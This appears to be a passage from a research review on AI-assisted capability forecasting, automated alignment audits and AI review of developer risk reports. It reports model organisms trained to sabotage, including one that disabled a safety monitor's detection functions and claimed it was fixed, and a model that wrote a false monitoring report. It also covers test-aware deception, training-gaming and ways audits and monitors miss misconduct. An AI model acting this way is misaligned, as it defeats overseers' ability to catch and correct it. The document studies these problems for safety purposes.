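Some forecasts have also overestimated progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares how OpenAI's systems perform on real research work with extrapolations of METR's chart and with AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress. The length of task that the systems could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either had implied. The comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures, so the result may not hold for every laboratory.

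These findings are compatible. People tend to underestimate future benchmark scores and may overestimate how much benchmark progress carries over to ordinary work. An AI forecaster could beat the experts on benchmarks simply by predicting faster progress, and still mislead a laboratory about what its next model will do in practice. It would also have little to learn from, since Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration. AI already contributes modestly to the field, as language models drafted most of their review while people directed and checked the work.

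### Can language models predict AI results?

Several studies have tested whether language models can predict how AI systems will perform. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, gave GPT-5 written descriptions of benchmarks, without their names or results, and asked what GPT-4 or GPT-4o had scored on them. On 1,523 results from 2025 papers, GPT-5 was off by an average of 14.8 points out of 100, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the average score. In a small comparison, GPT-5 did better than seven PhD students on the same items. The students made 140 predictions and were off by an average of 19.6 points. An average error of nearly 15 points is still far too large for a rule that triggers a pause at a benchmark score of, say, 80%.

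Language models assess an AI system better when they are given its name, but this advantage would disappear for an unreleased system. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tested a language model on filling in missing benchmark scores using results from five similar models. The language model often predicted well when given the real names of the models and benchmarks, and the study attributes this advantage to what it recalled about them.

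Predicting the results of new experiments is closer to what an assessor would need. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas, then showed it new pairs and asked which idea worked better. With a paper search tool, it was right on 64.4% of 45 pairs, while the majority view of five experts was right on 48.9%. Its lead shrinks to two pairs when compared with the best expert on each topic, who together scored 60.0%. The system also scored 63.6% on a small set of unpublished ideas, which it couldn't have seen in training. GPT-4.1 without the extra training scored close to 50%.

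Newer models seem to do better without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could predict the effects of 269 changes to working machine-learning programs. AI models proposed the changes, which were then carried out. The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the effect right 82% of the time. Its R² was 0.49, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means useless ones. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.38 overall, but it ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. The models showed no sign of favouring their own ideas. The study had no human comparison group.

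Bansal and colleagues also conclude that every model underestimates large effects, since Opus 5.5's predictions rose by only 0.61 for each unit of actual change. This seems doubtful, because a forecaster with incomplete information should predict smaller changes than the ones that occur. If Opus 5.5's forecasts were right on average, this slope would equal their R², which is 0.49. The slope is higher than that, so when Opus 5.5 predicts a large effect, the actual effect is about 20% smaller on average.

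Jaffe and Sherburn asked several models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments and measured the models' errors relative to the usual change from one experiment to the next. Guessing that nothing would change gave an error of 0.608, and random variation made an error below about 0.211 impossible. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by about October 2030, which may be after the decisions their predictions are supposed to inform.

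Better access to data may improve forecasts more than waiting for better models. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) used 2,653 records of AI experiments in nine research settings to test how well Claude Opus 5 ranked untried changes, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. Across five settings, the model averaged 0.51 from general knowledge and 0.77 when it could read records of earlier experiments in the same setting. With the records, it also beat two simple statistical methods that used the same data, but without the records it did worse than one of those methods in four of the five settings. In one setting, records raised its score from 0.61 to 0.89, while maximum reasoning raised it only to 0.65. A laboratory's own assessor, with access to its private results, would probably forecast much better than an outsider's.

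There is little direct evidence on how well AI can forecast the capabilities of next-generation models. In all of these studies, models predict either the scores of existing systems or the results of experiments far smaller than frontier training runs. None of them compares an AI's forecast of a more capable model's abilities, made before that model was trained, with human forecasts and a simple trend line. A laboratory could run this test on its next few models at little cost.

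### How tests fall behind

Even the present level of capability can be higher than anyone knows. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model this with a single scale of danger. A system's true level is y, the threshold is y*, and r(u) is the sensitivity of the available tests at level u. If tests never overstate the danger, the chance that they have revealed a crossing is

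1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

The chance of detecting that an AI system has crossed a capability threshold is zero at the moment of crossing and rises as the system moves further past it. If sensitivity is constant at 1 per doubling of ability, the chance of detection is 63% one doubling past the threshold and 86% after two. If nobody has built tests for the range just above the threshold, the chance stays at zero until the system has passed through that range.

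Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, adds the cost of evaluation to the model. He projects AI ability from 2025 to 2030 using METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles every seven months. METR's data also suggest that doubling a task's length doubles the cost of running a test. A complete evaluation needs tasks ranging from those the AI nearly always solves to those it nearly always fails, and an evaluator who is short of money drops the hardest ones first. The threshold is a task length of about two weeks.

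In Bova's simulations, evaluators who use a weighted share of tasks solved, as most benchmarks do, detect the threshold crossing late, and may miss it altogether, unless they have nearly the full budget. Evaluators who fit METR's curve instead detect it about on time, even after large budget cuts.

METR's curve did well partly because Bova generated the simulated results from a curve of the same shape. Real evaluators can't be sure that the curve keeps that shape beyond the tasks they have tested, and METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours suggests that relying on it is unsafe. The budget problem may also be worse than Bova assumes. In his model, the cost of a complete evaluation doubles whenever the horizon does, so if the horizon doubles every four months, the cost grows eightfold in a year. At that pace, a system with a 12-hour horizon would reach his threshold in about 18 months,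 compared with 32 months at the pace he used.

### From capability to risk

Risk depends on access and defences as well as capabilities, so even a correct forecast of a 96-hour horizon would not be enough to estimate it. A 50% success rate is too low for most businesses, but an attacker who can make five independent attempts has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If a defender notices the first failure and shuts the attacker out, the chance stays at 50%.

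An overall capability score can also hide a specific dangerous ability. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. A perfect forecast of the model's score on Anthropic's own capability index would have shown that the model would be unusually capable, but not that it would have this skill, which Anthropic discovered by testing the model.

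## Using AI to test models and produce evidence of danger

Testing a model for dangerous behaviour takes a lot of labour. Somebody has to invent a situation in which the model could do harm, build the files and tools it would find there, run the test many times and read the results. AI systems now do much of this work. Anthropic has used its auditing tool, Petri, to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Such tools mostly test whether a model behaves badly when it gets the chance, for example by deceiving its user or sabotaging its work, rather than how skilled it is.

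### Inside an automated audit

In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an audit starts with a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario, usually written by a human researcher. In one scenario, an AI adviser at a wealth management firm learns from a file that an update the next day will make it favour high-risk investments for every client because they bring in more fees. The audit tests whether the adviser tries to prevent the change.

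One model, the auditor, turns the instruction into a test. It writes the client files, plays the firm's partner, and makes up a plausible result whenever the tested model uses a tool. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else, or write the first words of the tested model's reply. A second model, the judge, quotes the important passages of the transcript, then scores the behaviour from 1 to 10 on 36 scales, such as deception and self-preservation. Quoting first makes the judge less likely to invent details.

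Petri makes tests much faster to build. An experiment on written reasoning that first took Anthropic more than an afternoon to build took about 15 minutes with Petri. For a survey of 14 models, the company ran 111 seed instructions with five auditors and had five judges score every transcript, which gave 2,775 scores for each model.

The choice of judge affects the scores. GPT-5 rated several OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did, and o4-mini gave mostly 1s and 10s. When one judge scores the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores correlate at only about 0.75 to 0.85. Anthropic recommends that people read a sample of transcripts, and uses the scores mainly to compare models. An average score can't give the probability of trouble in ordinary use, because the scenarios are designed to provoke trouble.

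Existing AI auditors also make the model under test look safer than it is, according to *ANCHOR* (2026), because they often refuse to play a malicious user who wants to cause a catastrophe, or fail to get a harmful result. ANCHOR's auditor plays such users and bases its tests on real-world cases.

### Tests on models with planted flaws

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's flaws, so nobody can say how many an audit missed. Researchers therefore test auditors on model organisms, the deliberately flawed models that Carlsmith proposed using AI to build. Because the researchers know each model's flaw, they can count how often an auditor finds it.

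Anthropic trained one such model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. The company then gave the model to an AI investigator, one of three agents described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when Anthropic combined the findings of many runs. The second agent builds evaluations, and 88% of them measured what they were supposed to. The third holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

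In a later and much larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two kinds of further training on each version to stop it from confessing.

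The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the model's behaviour was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best extra tool. That tool uses another model to write many openings, which the suspect model continues as plain text outside the chat format. There, it may reveal things it would hide as an assistant. The hardest models to investigate were those trained on example conversations and then given the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

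The investigator often had good evidence and failed to use it. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a simpler version of the best tool, the investigator never tried it. One model became more enthusiastic as conversations went on. The investigator had summaries that described this directly, but it mistook the behaviour for flattery. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so stronger investigators may well do better.

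AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, since an investigator can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A laboratory would need to know both how often an auditor misses flaws and how often it flags sound models. Suppose 10% of new models have a serious hidden flaw and an auditor detects it 58% of the time. If the auditor never flags a sound model, a clean audit lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 4.5%. With a 22% detection rate, it lowers the chance only to 8%. If the auditor detects 58% of flaws but also flags one sound model in five, a flagged model has only a 24% chance of being flawed.

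In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two versions that had no such training. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. A researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and got all five right. He put the chance that a model was a saboteur above 97% for the three that were and below 50% for each of the other two. One of the two models without sabotage training wrote a clearly false report when it was supposed to be monitoring another system, which someone would have had to follow up in a real audit.

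Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had caught the others in individual transcripts, including one in which a model wrote that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, but averaging hid this evidence. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 and the rest score 2, the average is only 2.08. The researcher succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A program could also pick these out, so this weakness may be fairly easy to fix, but the experiment doesn't show that AI can do the whole job yet.

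The saboteurs were also easy targets, because they had not been trained to hide their sabotage. Planted flaws may be easier to find in general. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, while a flaw that arises during ordinary training may be more diffuse. An auditor's failure on a model organism is therefore more informative than its success. An auditor that misses an overt saboteur will probably miss a careful one, but catching an overt saboteur is only weak evidence that it would catch a careful one. Model organisms can show that a flaw is possible and what it looks like, but not how often it arises naturally, because the researchers put it there.

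Limited time also constrains testing, because a short review can easily miss behaviour that is both rare and serious. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview. The model passed, but Anthropic found problems in its own safety processes once staff were using it. The company says the model rarely takes misaligned actions, but that these can be very concerning.

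### From a thousand queries to a billion

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of finding no dangerous answers, but a billion queries would produce about 1,000 of them. Even if the rate were one in 100 million, a billion queries would have a 99.995% chance of producing at least one. If a test of 1,000 queries finds no dangerous answers, it only rules out rates above about 0.3% (with 95% confidence), and a rate of 0.3% would mean three million dangerous answers in a billion queries.

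Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that models in public use answer billions of queries a day. Their method gets more information from a small test by measuring how close each query comes to producing the behaviour. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. If a model refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000 and complies once, p is 0.0001. For n queries with one answer each, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is

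1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Much of this risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest p. The task is therefore to predict how high p will be for the worst query in a much larger sample. Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood. They first turn each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of the three shapes the theory allows. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then far enough into the tail

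log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. One query in n scores above ψₙ when S(ψₙ) = 1/n, so

ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a, and the forecast for the worst query is p = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

On this line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In an invented test of 1,000 queries, p is 1.8% for the worst query and 0.03% for the tenth worst, which marks the top 1 in 100. In natural logarithms, −log p is about 4 for the worst query and 8 for the tenth worst, so it halves with each tenfold increase in n. The line therefore predicts a p of about 14% for the worst query in 10,000 and 37% for the worst in 100,000. A tester who took only one answer to each of the original 1,000 queries would probably have seen nothing wrong.

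To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate with little compute from the probabilities the model gives to each word. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the result for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000.

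These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and a separate figure for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 is 86%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method is usually close but occasionally very wrong. It underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, so it is the safer guide to a release. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled many answers to each query and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when the worst query would have more than a 50% probability of producing such an answer.

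Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, but they think reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation. This seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 to a billion is six orders of magnitude. Suppose −log p is 40 for the worst query in the test. If it shrinks by a factor of 1.3 with each tenfold increase in queries, p for the worst query in a billion is about 0.025%. If it shrinks by a factor of 1.2, p is more than 100 times smaller. A line through ten points can easily be wrong by that much. The method also assumes that real queries resemble the test queries, but a determined attacker learns from each refusal and changes the next attempt.

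Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, suggest that the regular pattern may come largely from how harmfulness varies among the prompts, rather than from how one model's answers vary in a given situation. Their method estimates how often a single prompt produces a harmful answer. They blend a small open model with a version that no longer refuses harmful requests, measure how often each blend complies, and extend the trend to the original model. They tested whether the method could tell which prompts with no harmful answer in 100 attempts would produce one within 100,000. It did this as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many attempts. Laboratories usually have less safe versions of their own models, so they could use this method more easily than outsiders.

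### What would make the evidence clear

A sceptic can object that automated searches produce alarming examples even from sound models. If a sound model misreads one scenario in a thousand and does something strange, an audit of 2,100 transcripts has an 88% chance of finding at least one such case. Jones and colleagues point out that a search optimised to find bad behaviour can find cases too rare ever to come up in practice. The auditor can also cause the bad behaviour. Early versions of Petri's auditor sometimes pressured models into misbehaving. In tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, the auditor sometimes asked whether any authorities should know. A model that contacts the authorities after that question may only be following the auditor's suggestion.

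Measuring rates and running controls addresses most of this objection. If a model commits sabotage in 300 of 1,000 runs without prompting, and its predecessor does so in 2 of 1,000 under the same conditions, a lucky search can't explain the difference. Controls help identify the cause. In the whistleblowing tests, Anthropic placed models in fictional organisations, gave them routine tasks and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. It then changed the story so that the organisation did nothing wrong. In one version, a company secretly dumped clean water into the ocean, and the files said this was safe. Models still sometimes reported the company, though less often. They were apparently responding partly to the story's structure, and transcripts from the wrongdoing scenarios alone would not have shown this.

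Rates matter less for showing what a model can do. One working attack on a widely used browser proves that the model has the skill, provided an outside expert can reproduce it. A claim about what a model tends to do needs a rate, preferably one that holds up with a different auditor and judge. To check it, an outsider would also need the seed instructions, the exact model version and all the transcripts, including the uneventful ones.

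The tests must be realistic too, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Petri's early scenarios contained some obvious clues. Some messages carried dates from 2024, before the end of the tested model's training data. The auditor's messages used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users' messages did, and asked nearly six times as many questions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the tests harder to recognise. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* describes audits that run inside a real coding agent, with its actual tools and instructions, and revise the auditor's messages to make them more convincing. Together, these changes tripled the audits' win rate in comparisons of realism.

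Evidence for a pause should also point to a specific harm. A director can't tell what might happen from a self-preservation score of 7 out of 10. One of the saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' audit gave much clearer evidence. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, it made two of the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that the service was fixed. A director can see what would follow if a model did this to the company's real monitor, and can ask how often it happens and who would notice.

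Outsiders are gaining some ability to check such findings. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, and Anthropic published its findings. The UK's AI Security Institute uses Petri, and IT Brief New Zealand reports that Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit, took over Petri's development in 2026. But the most realistic tests may be the hardest for outsiders to repeat. Treutlein and colleagues trained their saboteur models on records of real work inside Anthropic, and companies will rarely publish such records. An outside assessor would probably have to rerun these tests inside the company.

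## AI judgement in developers' risk reports

Somebody has to turn the scores and transcripts from automated audits into a statement about how dangerous a model is. Anthropic makes such statements in Risk Reports, which cover all of its models and the protections around them, and in system cards, which accompany each major new model and explain how that model changes the latest Risk Report. People do most of the judging. According to Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

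AI could play three roles in this process. It could check whether a report fairly describes what the company knows, rate one of the inputs (such as how badly a model behaved in a test), or estimate the risk itself. Anthropic has used Claude for checking and rating, but its staff still make the overall estimate.

### How Anthropic arrives at "very low"

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview considers whether a model with wide access inside a powerful organisation might tamper with its systems or decisions, and so make a later catastrophe more likely. To do harm this way, the model must attempt it and must also succeed:

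P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Anthropic judges the chance of an attempt from audits, staff use, training records and experience with earlier models. It judges the chance that an attempt would succeed from its monitoring and computer security. If these chances were 5% and 2%, the risk would be their product, 0.1%. But Anthropic states its overall conclusion in words, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". One reader may take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another may take it to mean 1 in 100,000, and nobody can calculate a Brier score without a numerical probability.

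Much of the evidence behind these words already depends on AI judgement. In the assessment of Opus 4.8, the automated audit alone had about 2,600 sessions. Opus 4.7 also summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated how worrying each summary was. Anthropic estimates that experts spent over a hundred hours on the whole assessment. In a hundred hours, a person could read 6,000 transcripts at one minute each.

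People see an even smaller share of the agents' everyday work at the company. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the system flags one or two transcripts per thousand. These figures imply that people read roughly one transcript in every one to two million. A claim that monitoring has found no sabotage therefore depends heavily on which transcripts the automated reviewers pass to people.

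### Mythos Preview reads the Opus 4.7 report

In April 2026, Anthropic also began to publish an AI's opinion of the report itself. Shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, it gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the system card's alignment section, which covers deception, recklessness and similar misbehaviour. Mythos Preview also had access to relevant staff discussions on Slack. Anthropic asked it whether the draft was a broadly accurate summary of the company's internal investigations, and whether the draft misrepresented anything or left out important concerns.

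*Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7*, a commentary from the day of the release, quotes the reply at length. Mythos Preview called the section "a fair summary" and, according to the commentary, found that the draft disclosed the three issues that staff had discussed most. The first was that Opus 4.7 showed more awareness of being tested. The second was that its deception rose more than in recent earlier models when researchers suppressed its internal sense of being tested. The third was that it had become worse at handling some kinds of misuse.

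The review also criticised some headline bullets as "milder" than the detailed sections below them, or than the language researchers had used while working. It noted that the team had put the assessment together "under real time pressure", had wanted longer to explain the results on test awareness, and had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. Mythos Preview advised readers to weigh the conclusions with these limits in mind. An outsider could have compared the bullets with the detailed sections, but not with the researchers' internal discussions.

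Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, thinks developers should use this method more. thezvi quotes his argument in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. Outsiders can't read the company's messages, so they normally have to trust its judgement on a messy question that it has reasons to answer in its own favour. If an AI of well-understood character makes the judgement, outsiders only have to trust that the company isn't lying about the AI's answer. This seems right, because people deceive themselves about messy questions much more readily than they fabricate a document.

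The argument assumes that the company published the only review it ran. If a reviewer calls a misleading draft fair 20% of the time, a company that ran the review ten times would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one favourable verdict, and could publish only that one. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but a developer could rule it out by committing in advance to publish every run.

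thezvi points out that Anthropic also asked a fairly narrow question. Mythos Preview judged whether the report matched the internal investigations, and if the whole team had been wrong about Opus 4.7, a faithful summary would have been wrong too. He adds that the prompt did not feel like full permission to speak freely. He would like selected outsiders to question Mythos Preview at length while it has internal access, with monitoring to protect trade secrets, and he would also let it investigate on its own.

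The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suggested testing the method by making the summary unreasonable to various degrees and seeing whether the verdict changes. A developer could delete a serious concern from the draft, or soften a bad result, and count how often the reviewer objects. Suppose readers start out 90% confident that a report is fair, and the reviewer approves 95% of fair reports. If it also approves 60% of doctored ones, its approval raises their confidence only to about 93%. If it approves 10% of doctored ones, their confidence rises to about 99%. Without this kind of test, nobody knows how often the reviewer approves doctored reports.

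### The Opus 4.8 review

Anthropic repeated the exercise six weeks later for Opus 4.8. This time, Mythos Preview found information about its earlier review on Slack and by default produced a very similar one. Anthropic told it to avoid those discussions and listed places where it might come across them. This makes Shlegeris's test even more important, because a reviewer that repeats its last verdict will approve a bad report as readily as a good one.

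The main worry among staff was now that Opus 4.8 speculated about how its work would be graded. In about 0.1% of training episodes, it reasoned about satisfying the grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's short review in full. Mythos Preview judged the assessment "broadly accurate and candid" and found no false statements, but it suggested three improvements:

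- The draft concluded that the speculation about graders had not affected outward behaviour. It should make clearer that no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, in which a model behaves well in order to score well in training.
- Staff had noticed the model stopping work early and presenting this as a matter of principle. Reported evidence from the model's internal activity suggested that it recognised the shortcut, and the draft could connect the two findings more explicitly.
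- The authors should confirm that a claim about transcripts from late in training held for the version they were about to release.

Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of training-gaming. But its published key findings include the claim that the trend "did not translate to more unwanted outward behavior", without the caveat about missing tests. The published list of complaints from pilot users includes early stopping but does not connect it to the internal evidence. Readers of these passages would have to consult the review to find the caveat and the connection.

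As far as the published record shows, neither review changed the risk level or delayed a release. This is unsurprising, because comments on a near-final draft can improve the wording, but a missing test may take weeks to build and run. An AI reviewer would probably have more influence if it read the testing plan at the start, when the team could still add tests.

*Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, reports that in July Anthropic still described the alignment risk of its new model as very low but higher than before Mythos Preview. Anthropic then raised the level to "low" in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A reviewer that compares a draft with internal discussions can't warn of an incident that nobody at the company has noticed.

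Such a reviewer should be good at catching inconsistencies if it gets the whole document. In the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the executive summary gave the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June. The Opus 4.8 review covered only the draft alignment section, so a review with the same scope would have missed this discrepancy.

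### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic also uses Claude to rate how much of its research AI is doing, which gives some idea of how far Carlsmith's feedback loop has gone. It previously relied partly on asking its staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, questions the reliability of the staff's answers because METR's own research found that people have difficulty giving calibrated answers to similar surveys. METR also objects that the report overlooks the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

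The R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in September 2026, partly addresses both objections. It draws on records of work, including Slack messages, and measures partial automation on a scale that Epoch AI developed, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

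Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Business Today reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. The line between AL3 and AL4 looks especially hard to draw from written records, because it depends on how closely a person directed the work, and people don't write down every instruction.

If 26% of the work was rated AL4, at least 64% was rated AL3. If the rater mistook one in ten pieces of AL3 work for AL4, then about 71% of the work was really AL3, and Claude led only about 19%. The February figure is some evidence against an error rate that high, which would have put more than 1% of the work at AL4 in February too, unless AL3 work was then quite rare. Even a rise to 19% would be steep for six months.

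Comparing months also requires the same rater, or an equally strict one. If Anthropic used a newer model for the August records, it could rerun that model on the February ones. It could also ask people to rate a random sample without seeing Claude's ratings. Outsiders may soon be able to do this themselves. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

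Even a perfectly accurate index would not show how much faster research is going. If human time were the only limit, the 26% of work led by Claude took none of it, and everything else went at its old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). If Claude also made the remaining work 1.5 times as fast, research would go about twice as fast (1.5/0.74). Whether research has doubled in speed therefore depends greatly on how much Claude speeds up the work it does with people, which the 26% figure doesn't cover. Limits on computing power would reduce the gain.

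The index is therefore compatible both with Anthropic's separate judgement in April that AI had not compressed two years of progress into one and with METR's later estimate that progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Anthropic kept its judgement for Opus 4.8, which was less capable than Mythos Preview. A laboratory could use the index to set a threshold, such as pausing when Claude leads half of the work, but it would need other evidence that half was the dangerous level.

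### Drafting and attacking a safety case

Checking a report against internal discussions is different from checking whether its argument is sound. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "letting our staff use this model will not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe", and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. Anthropic's argument about Mythos Preview has roughly this form. Its conclusion rests on the claims that the model is unlikely to attempt sabotage and that the company would probably stop an attempt. The first claim rests partly on continuity with similar earlier models, which showed no sign of dangerous hidden goals.

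An AI could draft such a case by attaching each test result to the claim it supports and listing the assumptions that connect them. When a new result replaced an old one, the AI could find every claim that depended on the old result. This would save a lot of work, but it would also make persuasive documents easy to produce, so AI is probably more useful as a critic. As a critic, it would assess how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were false.

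Anthropic acknowledges several weaknesses that a critic would look for. The gap in ability between Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, was larger than the gaps between earlier releases, which weakens the continuity argument. The company had not measured how well its checks catch faulty training environments, and knew that some had slipped through. Its model organisms were versions of Claude Sonnet 4, a much less capable model. An AI critic would therefore have to find other weaknesses to add much.

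An AI reviewing a risk report could check the claim that the sources of evidence are often independent. Suppose an audit and a training monitor would each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both miss it only 4% of the time, but if the same trick works on both, that rises to 20%. A human reader can easily overlook a shared assumption when the two pieces of evidence are 50 pages apart, and an AI that compares every pair of claims may be more likely to notice it.

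Mythos Preview's comment about training-gaming was a small attack of this kind, because it identified a conclusion that no direct test supported. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, makes similar points about that card and warns that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. Carlsmith's larger idea, in which AI systems draft whole safety cases and search them for flaws, goes well beyond what Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to do.

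### Language models in place of risk experts

To estimate the risk itself, an AI assessor would have to produce a probability or an expected loss. Risk analysts usually break such a question into factors that experts can judge separately. For cyberattacks, a simple model is

expected damage per year = N × A × p × D

where N is the number of criminal groups, A is the number of attacks each makes in a year, p is the chance that an attack succeeds and D is the average damage from a success. Suppose 200 groups each make two attacks a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $3 million. The expected damage is $60 million. If a new AI model draws in another 100 groups and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $144 million.

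The experts estimate how much an AI model with certain test results would change each factor, usually giving a range. A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which it draws a value from every range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range for the total damage.

A language model can stand in for the experts. The analyst gives it a professional role, the test results and a description of one factor, then asks for a range and the reasons for it. The analyst repeats this with other roles, such as a network defender and a former police investigator, and combines the answers. The laboratory could rerun the exercise after every new test result, which would be too slow and expensive with a human panel. The exercise would also require the assessor to explain how the capability a benchmark measures could lead to harm, which asking for a single overall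 probability does not.

A panel made of one language model is smaller than it looks. If each simulated expert's error has variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error in the average of n experts has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the errors of ten simulated experts each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the variance of their average is 0.82σ², compared with 0.1σ² for ten independent experts. The ten simulated experts are therefore worth about as much as 1.2 independent ones. Errors also compound because the damage estimate is the product of four factors. If the model's estimate of each factor is 50% too high, the damage estimate is about five times the true value.

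Human experts are a natural comparison for the language model. If both give similar ranges from the same evidence, the model has reproduced expert opinion, perhaps because it learned from documents that contain it. That would justify using the model as a cheaper substitute for the panel, but it wouldn't show that either is right, since very few forecasts of this kind have resolved.

Simulated experts could supply numbers where Anthropic now uses words, but a person would still have to decide whether to rely on those numbers. Anthropic could begin by having Claude make forecasts before the Responsible Scaling Officer makes each final decision. Claude would record the date and the probability of events such as a Claude model breaking into an outside organisation within months. Anthropic could then compare these probabilities with what happened and with forecasts its own specialists made on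 the same day.

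## Whether the AI assessor can be trusted

An AI assessor could mislead a laboratory by making an honest mistake, by sharing a blind spot with the system it assesses, or by distorting its estimate on purpose. Better training and more data reduce honest mistakes, and an assessor from another developer may not have the same blind spot. These measures offer little protection against an assessor that is trying to prevent a pause and is capable enough to hide the attempt.

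### Carlsmith's three objections

Carlsmith directed his three core objections at AI safety work of every kind, and he expects the details to vary with the task.

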